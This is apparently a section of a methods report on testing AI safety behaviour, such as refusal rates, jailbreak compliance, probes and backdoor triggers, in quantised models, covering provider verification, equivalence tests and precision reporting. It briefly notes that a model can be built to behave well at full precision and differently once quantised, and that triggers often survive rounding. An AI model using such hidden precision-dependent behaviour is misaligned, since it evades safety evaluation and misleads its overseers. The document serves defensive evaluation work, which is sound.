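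Kadadekar used the same approach to test batch size. vLLM has an optional batch-invariant mode, whose kernels give the same result at any batch size. Kadadekar took 55 prompts whose labels had changed in earlier runs and repeated them in both modes with the same models, card and vLLM version. In the normal mode 22 labels changed again, and in the batch-invariant mode none did. The experiment is little help in estimating how common such changes are, because Kadadekar chose the prompts for their instability, but it is strong evidence that the batch-dependent kernels caused them.

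Comparing finished replies can exaggerate a numerical difference, since one changed token alters everything after it. An evaluator can avoid this by feeding both builds the same fixed text and comparing the probabilities they give to each next token. This takes only one pass through the model per text, but it cannot replace the refusal test.

### Checking what a provider serves

An evaluator using a commercial host usually can't change the precision while keeping the rest of the system fixed, and may not know which build is running. Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR to check the build from the output text. The verifier needs a trusted copy of the model and the random seed the provider used.

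Many engines sample by adding a random number to each token's logit and taking the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the random number, which the seed determines. A verifier who has the seed can therefore work out which token the trusted model would have chosen. The score for each position is

z(verifier's token) − z(provider's token)

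with both totals taken from the trusted model. The score is zero when the tokens match.

Suppose the trusted model gives two tokens logits of 5.0 and 4.8, the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.4, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 5.3 and 5.2, so the verifier expects the first token. If rounding raises the second logit to 5.0 in the provider's build, the second token's total there is 5.4, and the provider sends that token. The score is 0.1. Harmless numerical differences can also produce a mismatch like this, so the verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with that of runs known to be correct.

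Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the verifier and provider used the same configuration, more than 98% of tokens matched. The method separated 4-bit weights from BF16 almost perfectly within 300 output tokens. An FP8 cache, which is a smaller change, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

Detection becomes harder if the provider's engine or hardware differs from the verifier's. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching from vLLM to Transformers changed the scores about as much as an FP8 cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left those runs out of their main comparison, reasoning that users have to decide how much difference between engines they will accept. A flagged provider may therefore be running the right weights in different software.

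Not every provider reveals or accepts a seed. At temperature 0 the random term disappears, so an evaluator can send greedy requests and check the replies without a seed. The evaluator can also measure how likely the replies are under the trusted model, but this needs about 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect changes such as quantisation, and a provider could defeat it by adjusting the temperature. The statistical test used on the GLM services needs only replies from the two services, but it does not identify which setting caused a difference.

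Token-DiFR also requires the verifier to run the full-precision model, which someone with a small graphics card cannot do. However, the verifier only has to process finished text, which is often three to five times faster than generating it, so renting a larger card briefly may be enough. If the check reveals a 4-bit build, the evaluator still has to run the safety prompts on both builds to find out whether refusal has changed.

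## Which conclusions a low-precision test can support

A 4-bit test gives direct evidence only about the quantised build tested, on the prompts used. Researchers usually want to draw broader conclusions, and each of these depends on a separate assumption about what quantisation left unchanged.

| Claim | Assumption it needs | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The tested build behaves this way | The engine, chat template and scoring worked as intended | A software bug or a scoring error |
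| The original behaves this way too | Rounding did not create the behaviour or change its rate much | A fault caused by rounding, or a shift |
| The original lacks the behaviour | Rounding did not remove it | An erased or weakened behaviour |
| Model A is safer than model B | Rounding shifts both models by similar amounts | Shifts of different size or direction |
| A probe works on the original | Scores keep their ranking and their offset | A moved threshold or a turned direction |

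### The tested build itself

A claim about only the tested build needs no assumption about precision, but it can still be wrong. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) measured an average accuracy of 17.7% for a 4-bit build of Llama 3.3 70B in vLLM, compared with 57.2% for the original. A spot check in Transformers showed a much smaller drop, so they suspect a bug in vLLM. The low score was real for that build in that engine, but attributing it to 4-bit weights would have been a mistake.

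The scoring method can distort results just as badly. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, scored the same answers from one 16-bit model with two filters that extract the final number. Accuracy was 23.2% with the stricter filter and 56.6% with the other, because the stricter one rejected answers written with a dollar sign. Reading a few dozen replies would probably have exposed either problem.

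The result also doesn't extend to other 4-bit builds of the same model. Singh made five GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B, varying only the sample of calibration text drawn from a fixed collection. The best and worst copies differed by 6.4 points in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Singh also compared GPTQ with AWQ on eight combinations of model and benchmark, and in five of them the calibration sample determined which quantiser scored higher. These are accuracy results, but they are a reason not to generalise about a quantiser's safety from one build.

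### Finding a behaviour at 4 bits

The more specific a behaviour seen in a 4-bit build, the more likely the original model is to share it. Rounding is unlikely to produce a particular sentence in response to a particular odd string by chance, so a trigger that works at 4 bits very probably exists in the original. Vaguer faults are weaker evidence. On 10.5% of 200 harmless prompts, Kaya's MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B failed to end its reply and went on to invent a message from the user. The original never did this. The fault still occurred on 8.5% of prompts after Kaya unpacked the weights to BF16, so it came from the rounded weights. Someone who had only the MXFP4 build could easily have reported the fault as a flaw in Qwen2.5-3B.

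Even if both builds have the behaviour, its rate at 4 bits may differ from its rate at 16 bits. With no opening supplied, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 6.4% of Kaya's harmful requests at 16 bits and 1.4% in MXFP4. The MXFP4 test would correctly show that the original sometimes complies, but would understate how often by a factor of more than four.

Running the prompts that succeeded on the 4-bit model on the original model takes little compute and can confirm that the original shares the behaviour. It can't show how often the original complies, because it leaves out every prompt on which only the original would have complied.

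### Finding nothing at 4 bits

A negative result from a 4-bit model is harder to apply to the original model. If testers find no working trigger in the 4-bit version, the original may not have one, or quantisation may have disabled it.

If 300 prompts produce no instance of the behaviour, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a rate of 1% would give zero in 300 only about 5% of the time. That bound applies only to the tested build and to prompts like those in the test. If the behaviour has a trigger and none of the prompts contained it, the test gives no information about what the trigger does.

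Testing more prompts tightens the bound for the 4-bit build but cannot rule out that rounding erased a behaviour present in the original. Suppose a researcher initially thinks the original is equally likely to contain a trigger or not, and that rounding erases such triggers 20% of the time. If a perfect test of the 4-bit build finds nothing, there is still a 17% probability (0.2/1.2) that the original contains one. The 20% is only an illustration. Most of the triggers that researchers have measured survived rounding, but the figure could be much higher for unlearning, because 4-bit rounding often restored the forgotten text.

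A positive control can help to estimate how likely quantisation is to remove a behaviour. The researcher trains a known behaviour into the same model by a similar method, quantises the model in the same way and checks whether the behaviour remains. People who use model organisms to test detectors need this check anyway.

Rounding can hide a behaviour without erasing it completely. At the rates Kaya measured for Llama-3.2-3B, in a test with 50 harmful requests, the MXFP4 build would comply with none of them about half the time, compared with about 4% of the time for the original.

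### Ranking two models

Using the same quantiser on two models looks like a fair comparison, but it does not make their shifts equal. The gap between models A and B at 4 bits is

gap at 4 bits = gap at 16 bits + (shift of A − shift of B)

On Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts, the second term was large enough to reverse the ranking:

| Model | Complied at 16 bits | Complied at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
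| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.5% | 33.5% |

At 16 bits, Qwen3-4B looks far safer than Llama-3.2-3B, with a lead of 21.5 points. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B looks slightly safer, although a 3-point gap on 200 prompts could easily be chance. Quantisation therefore moved the gap by 24.5 points. On the 400 new prompts it moved the gap by only about 14 points, which would not have been enough to reverse a 21.5-point lead. A ranking at 4 bits is therefore good evidence about the original models only when the lead is well above the change in the gap that quantisation could reasonably be expected to cause. For small chat models, a lead of 5 points is not enough. The same lead can still be useful to someone choosing between the two 4-bit builds, provided the test is large enough to establish it.

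### Carrying a probe back to the original

A researcher who has only the 4-bit copy may fit a probe on it and want to claim that the probe also works on the original model. This is the reverse of the transfer described in the probe section, and again the probe's threshold is more likely to fail than its ranking.

Testing the claim requires running the probe on the original model with labelled prompts, because Kadadekar found that a build can behave differently even when its refusal direction hardly changes. *Silent Alarm* (2026) proposes a more detailed comparison of how models represent danger at different precisions. It identifies the kind of scenario, the direction of the change and the layers involved. This comparison could show where a probe is likely to fail, but the labelled test would still be necessary.

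Successful transfer between precisions in one model is also weak evidence that transfer will succeed in another. In *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift*, reusing a 16-bit map of attention heads at 4 bits reduced overlap about three times as much in Qwen2.5-0.5B as in Llama-3.2-1B (0.099 against 0.032).

### A paired check

Except for the claim about the tested build, all of these claims become much safer if the researcher can run part of the test on the original. For a rate such as refusal, the check has four steps:

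1. Before seeing any results, choose a margin, meaning the largest shift that would not change the conclusion.
2. Draw a random subset of the test prompts and run it on the 16-bit and 4-bit builds, with the same engine, template, decoding settings and judge.
3. Run an 8-bit build on the same prompts.
4. Compute the shift between the 16-bit and 4-bit builds with its 90% interval, and call the builds equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

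The last step is an equivalence test. The primer *Equivalence Tests* describes it as two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin. An ordinary significance test checks for evidence of a difference, and a small test can easily miss a difference that exists. Singh found that about 71% of 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals were neither demonstrably equivalent within 2 points nor detectably different. Reporting "no significant difference" for those comparisons would be accurate but would not justify treating the models as interchangeable.

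For a shift d and churn c, both written as fractions, the 90% interval is approximately

d ± 1.645 · √((c − d²) / n)

In Kaya's test with supplied openings, Llama-3.2-3B had a shift of zero and a churn of 18.5% on 562 prompts. The interval for the shift runs from −3.0 to +3.0 points, so the two builds are equivalent within Kaya's margin of ±5 points, but this result would not establish equivalence within ±2. The human labels cover fewer replies and give an interval from −9.1 to +10.7 points, which is too wide to show whether the builds are equivalent within ±5.

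A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested how safety scores change when a program around the model organises its work. One such program, ReAct, changed the scores by a statistically significant amount, but the change was within the ±2 points that the study treated as negligible.

The margin should depend on the decision that the result will inform. *Safety Under Scaffolding* chose 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect whether someone deploys a model. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on a substantive criterion or a known noise floor rather than picking a round number. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses 3 points, which is less than the smallest gain from moving from a 3-billion- to a 7-billion-parameter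 model (5.2 points). Its verdicts hold for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points, so they may not hold at 2 or 4 points. None of the 16 published equivalence claims that Singh audited had a margin set in advance.

Using the same margin for every behaviour may also be too loose for some. A margin of ±5 percentage points is reasonable for a refusal rate near 70%, but if the original model complies with 1% of requests, a quantised build that complies with 4% could pass. Rare behaviours need a tighter margin, or one expressed as a ratio.

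The 8-bit build helps identify the cause of a shift. If the 8-bit and 4-bit builds shift by similar amounts, the quantised kernels or the way the engine loads quantised files are more likely causes than 4-bit rounding. Some labels will change at any precision. When Kübler and colleagues reran Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, or changed only the engine or the number or type of GPUs, 1.3–2.8% of answers changed between right and wrong, with no significant loss of accuracy.

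An 8-bit build can also replace an original that is too large for the available memory. At 8.5 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 74 GB instead of 140 GB. Kübler and colleagues tested several 8-bit builds of Llama 3.1 8B, and none lost more than 0.11 points of accuracy, but a 70B build with 8-bit weights and activations lost 0.61. Given these losses and the small refusal changes at 8 bits described earlier, an 8-bit build is a reasonable substitute when the margin is 5 points but a doubtful one when it is 1 point.

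### How many prompts the check needs

If the true shift is zero, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence is about

n = c · (1.645 + 1.282)² / m² ≈ 8.56 · c / m²

where c is the churn and m the margin, again as fractions. The 1.645 comes from the 90% interval. The 1.282 comes from the 80% power, because the interval can cross either end of the margin and each end gets half of the 20% chance of failure. Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, uses this value when the true difference is zero. His formula is for two separate groups, and putting churn in place of the variance adapts it to paired labels.

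| Churn | Margin ±5 points | Margin ±3 points | Margin ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 170 | 480 | 1,070 |
| 10% | 340 | 950 | 2,140 |
| 18% | 620 | 1,710 | 3,850 |

With 10% churn, about 340 prompts are enough for an equivalence margin of ±5 points, and about 2,100 for ±2. The number of prompts needed doubles if the churn doubles and quadruples if the margin is halved. By this formula, Kaya's 562 prompts gave about a 75% chance of establishing equivalence within 5 points at 18% churn.

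Singh's planning tables list fewer prompts because they use 0.842 in place of 1.282. At 10% churn and a margin of ±5, their formula gives 248 prompts, but the chance of success with that many is only about 60%. Reaching 80% takes nearly 40% more prompts than the tables list.

The test also needs more prompts if there is a true shift inside the margin. With a true shift of 2 points, a margin of ±5 points and 10% churn, it needs about 680 prompts, twice as many as with no shift. The churn is usually unknown beforehand, but a pilot of about 100 prompts gives a rough estimate. The researcher can count the changed labels without looking at which way they changed.

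To shrink the test set, Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times with random sampling on a large benchmark and removed the questions whose score never changed. This cut the set almost in half and kept 86% of the answers that changed in the 4-bit build. The ten extra runs are worthwhile only for someone who will test many builds. The shift is also larger on the smaller set than on the full one, so the margin has to be rescaled. This method is risky for triggers. If a trigger fires on every run at 16 bits, the scores on its prompts never change under sampling, so those prompts would be removed, even though a 4-bit build that had lost the trigger would differ on them.

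### If the original can run, why test at 4 bits?

If the aim is to estimate one rate on a few hundred prompts, a researcher who can run the original model for the check should use it for the whole test, since this procedure then serves no purpose.

Running more prompts at 4 bits may only modestly improve an estimate of the original model's compliance rate. If the true rate is 30% and the original model answers 340 prompts, the standard error is about 2.5 points. A researcher could also run 5,000 prompts at 4 bits, including those 340, and adjust the 4-bit rate by the difference between the two models' rates on the shared prompts. This reduces the standard error to about 1.8 points if the models' outcomes differ on 10% of prompts, but only to about 2.3 if they differ on 18%.

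The 4-bit build is more useful when the work takes many runs. A researcher may try dozens of jailbreaks, rewrite the judge's instructions several times or compare many versions of a prompt before settling on a final test. This exploratory work needs no equivalence test, as long as the final claim is based on results from the original model or on a paired check. The main risk is discarding an idea that would have worked at 16 bits.

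Someone who could not afford to run the whole project on a large card may still be able to rent one briefly for this check. With replies of up to 128 tokens, 340 prompts require the original model to generate at most about 44,000 tokens.

### When people use the 4-bit build

Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, as Kaya notes, often made by a third party with a single command. A 4-bit test gives direct evidence about these copies, whereas the developer's 16-bit evaluation applies to them only if quantisation did not change the behaviour being tested. This problem does not arise for models released in 4-bit form, such as Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss.

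The paired check also works in this direction, and it needs fewer prompts if the only concern is that the copy might be less safe. A one-sided (non-inferiority) test only has to rule out a harmful shift larger than the margin. With 10% churn and a 5-point margin, it needs about 250 prompts instead of 340. A copy that refuses too much can still pass, so the check should also include harmless prompts.

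The test should use the exact file that people will run. Someone can deliberately produce a model that behaves well at full precision and differently once quantised, so passing a test at 16-bit does not by itself show that the 4-bit version is safe.

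## Stating numerical precision in published results

Readers can apply a published safety result to the file they run only if they know which file the evaluators tested. A precision statement should therefore let readers rebuild that file, or at least distinguish it from other builds of the same model. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, shows whether two people have the same file, but rebuilding the file requires the original checkpoint and the quantiser's settings.

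A paper should report more than "4-bit", because builds of a model with the same number of bits per weight can refuse at different rates. For NF4, naming the quantiser and its settings is enough, but authors who made their own GPTQ or AWQ build should also publish the quantised model file or the calibration sample.

### What to record

| Field | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Repository and commit hash | The owner can replace files under the same name |
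| Quantiser | Method, version, group size, layers left at 16 bits, calibration data | Two 4-bit builds can behave differently |
| Dtypes | Weights, activations, cache and arithmetic, each separately | "4-bit" can mean W4A16 or W4A4 |
| Engine and hardware | Engine name and version, type and number of GPUs | Engine defaults can change scores as much as rounding does |
| Batch settings | Batch size or number of parallel requests | Some answers change with the batch |
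| Adapter | Separate or merged, and whether merging came before quantisation | Rounding a merged model can erase the adapter's effect |
| Hosted model | Provider, endpoint, model identifier, first and last dates | The host may change the build |
| Probe | Build that produced the activations, dtype of the saved activations and of the fit | Thresholds may not carry over to another build |
| Comparison | Shift, churn and interval against full precision, or "none" | Readers need it to apply the result to the original |

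A commit hash identifies one version of a checkpoint's repository, while a branch name such as "master" refers to whichever version is newest. The evaluation tool EvalScope loads the "master" revision in FP16 by default. Someone who tests a BF16 checkpoint with these defaults runs it in a different format from the released one, and may not know which version they tested.

Probe studies have an extra format to report because researchers often save activations to disk and fit the probe later. Saving a BF16 model's activations in FP16, which has a narrower range, can turn the largest values into infinity. Averaging in BF16 can also cause errors. If a script adds 1,000 values of 1 in BF16, one at a time, the total stops at 256 because 257 rounds back to 256, so the average is 0.256 instead of 1. A direction computed this way could be badly wrong even though the model itself ran at full precision.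 Keeping the total in FP32 avoids the problem.

Here is a complete statement for a refusal test and a probe. The model, versions and results are invented.

> This invented example is a complete statement of precision. We tested Example-32B-Chat (commit 4e1f09c), quantised to NF4 with bitsandbytes 0.48, in groups of 64 with double quantisation and no calibration data. Embeddings, the output layer, activations, the cache and all arithmetic stayed in BF16. We used no adapter. We ran the main test in Transformers 4.57 on one RTX 4090, one prompt at a time, with greedy decoding, on 3–5 March 2026. We saved layer-32 activations from the 4-bit build in BF16 and fitted the probe in FP32. We did not test the probe on the original model. We ran a random 340 of our 2,000 prompts on both builds, using the same software on one rented H100. The BF16 original complied with 95 and the 4-bit build with 101.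 Labels differed on 34 prompts. Compliance was 1.8 points higher in the 4-bit build (90% interval −1.1 to +4.6), within the ±5-point margin we had set beforehand. The repository contains the model file's hash and the full log.

> **Invented example, inadequate.** We evaluated Example-32B-Chat in 4-bit on an RTX 4090.

The second statement gives the graphics card, which rarely matters much in a refusal test, but not the 4-bit build, which could be NF4, AWQ or Q4_K_M. If someone else tested the model and it refused less often, they couldn't tell whether the result had failed to replicate or they had used a different build.

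### What reporting standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, which so far covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. Its checklist has no item for number format or quantisation. Under the closest item, developers must state which versions of a model they tested and whether any was identical to the deployed version. If none was, they must also estimate the difference in capability to receive full credit.

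Under a strict reading of "identical", a developer who tests a model in BF16 and serves it in FP8 would have to report the difference. But developers could easily overlook it, because people don't usually think of the same model in another number format as a different version. The standard's sample text includes timestamps and the state of the safeguards, but not the number format. An estimate of the capability difference also would not show a change in refusals.

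McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to identify any model that grades the answers and describe how they modified it. Quantising the grading model should count as a modification, since 4-bit rounding changes some of its grades.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM checklist. STREAM has no item for numerical precision, so a system card could do well in such a comparison without mentioning precision. Stating the format takes little space, as the model card for Kimi K2 Thinking shows.

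The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides for two documents in which developers could state numerical precision. One is a Safety and Security Model Report, which signatories must give the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The other is the model documentation in the Transparency chapter. Signatories commit to keeping this documentation up to date and giving relevant information to companies that build the model into their own systems (European Commission, 2025). Those companies may run a quantised copy, so they need to know which build the developer's safety results describe.

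### What evaluators disclose

Government institutes differ in how much they disclose about precision, even from one evaluation to the next. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, gave a clear account in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI served the FP8 version instead of the FP16 one because, judging by a listing on OpenRouter, the developer Z.ai seems to serve FP8 to its own users. It ran the downloaded weights on its own cloud servers, and warns that tests through Z.ai's service or another host might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. The report names three types of GPU but no inference engine.

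To check that quantisation had not significantly reduced performance, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026. This check can expose a faulty set-up, but it could miss a loss of 2 or 3 points on GPQA-Diamond, where the score was 91.4 ± 2.0. Matching scores are also weak evidence that refusal behaviour has stayed the same. CAISI's own set of malicious cyber requests has 30 prompts, so one changed label would move the refusal rate by about 3 points.

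Other evaluations disclose less. CAISI (2026) names the GPUs on which it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not the format of the weights. In its summary of tests on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI gives no format and refers readers to an earlier report for its methods. In a joint evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) ran only selected tests on Kimi K3 because of its "hosting setup". They do not describe that set-up or state a number format, engine or provider.

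Missing details make it hard to explain discrepancies. CAISI's report of 8 July gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 ± 0.9 on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model writes software exploits. On 23 July, UK AISI / CAISI gave the same model 24%. The token budget, agent software, scoring or build could account for the difference, but readers cannot tell which.

NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), a notice seeking companies to host open models for CAISI, requires each host to have a checklist for testing that it serves models correctly. The listed requirements do not include number format. Adding it would be easy, and CAISI would not have to infer the format.

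Epoch AI publishes detailed logs for most of the benchmarks it runs, but its description of its methods does not cover precision or who hosts the open models it tests. Its scores sometimes differ from those others report. It measured 55% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, compared with the 65% its developer had claimed. Epoch AI attributes such gaps to evaluation settings, but often can't identify the exact cause because others don't report their prompt and temperature.

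### What an Inspect log records

Epoch AI's logs come from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, which writes a log for every task it runs, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists fields that include the model's name, the server's address, generation settings, package versions, the date and any settings changed during the run, but no dedicated field for dtype, quantiser or hardware. The "revision" field holds the git commit of the evaluation code, so it does not identify the weights.

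The log can still include a dtype if the user passes it as a model argument, such as "dtype=bfloat16", with a command-line option that UK AISI documents. If the user relies on a default dtype, the log may not include it. The logged package versions may also leave out an engine that runs on a separate server.

The simplest solution is to put the precision statement in the log's free-form metadata. Inspect also lets researchers add metadata after a run, along with the author, time and reason for the edit, so they can complete an old log without hiding that they changed it.

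### Closed services, changing hosts and pooled results

Someone who tests a closed model through an API can't inspect its weights or use Token-DiFR, the check on hosts described earlier, which requires a trusted copy of the model. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment compares that model with OpenAI and Anthropic models accessed through APIs, but gives no format for them. For such models, evaluators should write "precision not disclosed" rather than assume BF16, and should give the provider, endpoint, exact model identifier and dates. The result then applies to the service as it ran on those dates.

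A developer may regard the numerical format as commercially sensitive. For hazardous details, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer share them with an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the model report. The same approach could work for precision, where the third party might only need to confirm that the developer tested the same build it serves to customers.

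A host can also change an open model's numerical format without telling its customers. The Kimi team found widespread differences between Moonshot AI's own service and third-party ones, and plans a public leaderboard of hosts' results. Regular retests could reveal when a host's performance changes, but evaluators should also run their own check. They can send the same 100 prompts at the start and end of a study and count how many responses get a different label. If clearly more labels change than between two runs on the same day, the service has probably changed, though not necessarily its precision. Anyone who uses a router such as OpenRouter should fix the host or record which one answered each request.

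Pooling refusal test results from several machines is usually safe if every machine ran the same build and engine with the same settings, but it is misleading if the builds differed. For example, if half the prompts went to an NF4 build that refuses 78% of them and half to a BF16 build that refuses 86%, the pooled refusal rate would be 82%, which is not the rate for either build.

The problem is worse when the conditions being compared run on different machines. If a fine-tuned model ran in NF4 on one machine and its baseline ran in BF16 on another, no analysis of those results can separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of precision. Researchers can avoid this by running both models on both machines, or by assigning prompts to machines at random and recording the build for every reply. Inspect can merge partial logs into one, but the separate logs are worth keeping in case a single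 set of model arguments doesn't describe every machine.

### A short minimum

Authors could reasonably object to writing a whole paragraph about the precision behind a refusal rate that takes up one line in a table. People filling in long checklists may also be tempted to copy old text without checking it. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that developers write model reports on tight commercial schedules. Their standard comes with a template, and many of the standard's criteria have a minimum level as well as a level for full credit.

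Precision reporting could also have a minimum. The main text would give the checkpoint and its revision, the quantiser and format, the engine and its version, and the result of any comparison with full precision. For the invented model, this fits in one sentence:

This invented example shows the minimum a paper should report: "We ran Example-32B-Chat (revision 4e1f09c) in Transformers 4.57, using bitsandbytes to quantise it to NF4 in groups of 64. Compliance on 340 prompts was 1.8 points higher than in BF16 (90% interval −1.1 to +4.6)."

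For a 16-bit run, a paper can state "BF16, as released" instead of naming a quantiser and reporting a comparison. For a hosted model, it can give the provider, endpoint, dates and format (or "not disclosed") in place of details the evaluator can't know. Even this much would improve on current practice, since many papers do not name their inference engine.

GPU type and batch size can usually go in the log because they have had much less effect on refusal than the quantiser and engine. They matter much more when a model writes long chains of reasoning and the benchmark has only a few dozen problems, so in that case they belong in the main text. A study that merges an adapter or fits a probe should also describe that step in the main text.

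Publishing the log takes little extra work. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes a command that exports a run's configuration and a way to read a log's header without its samples. Authors can therefore release their settings without the harmful prompts and replies, though they should first check the header for private server addresses and file paths.
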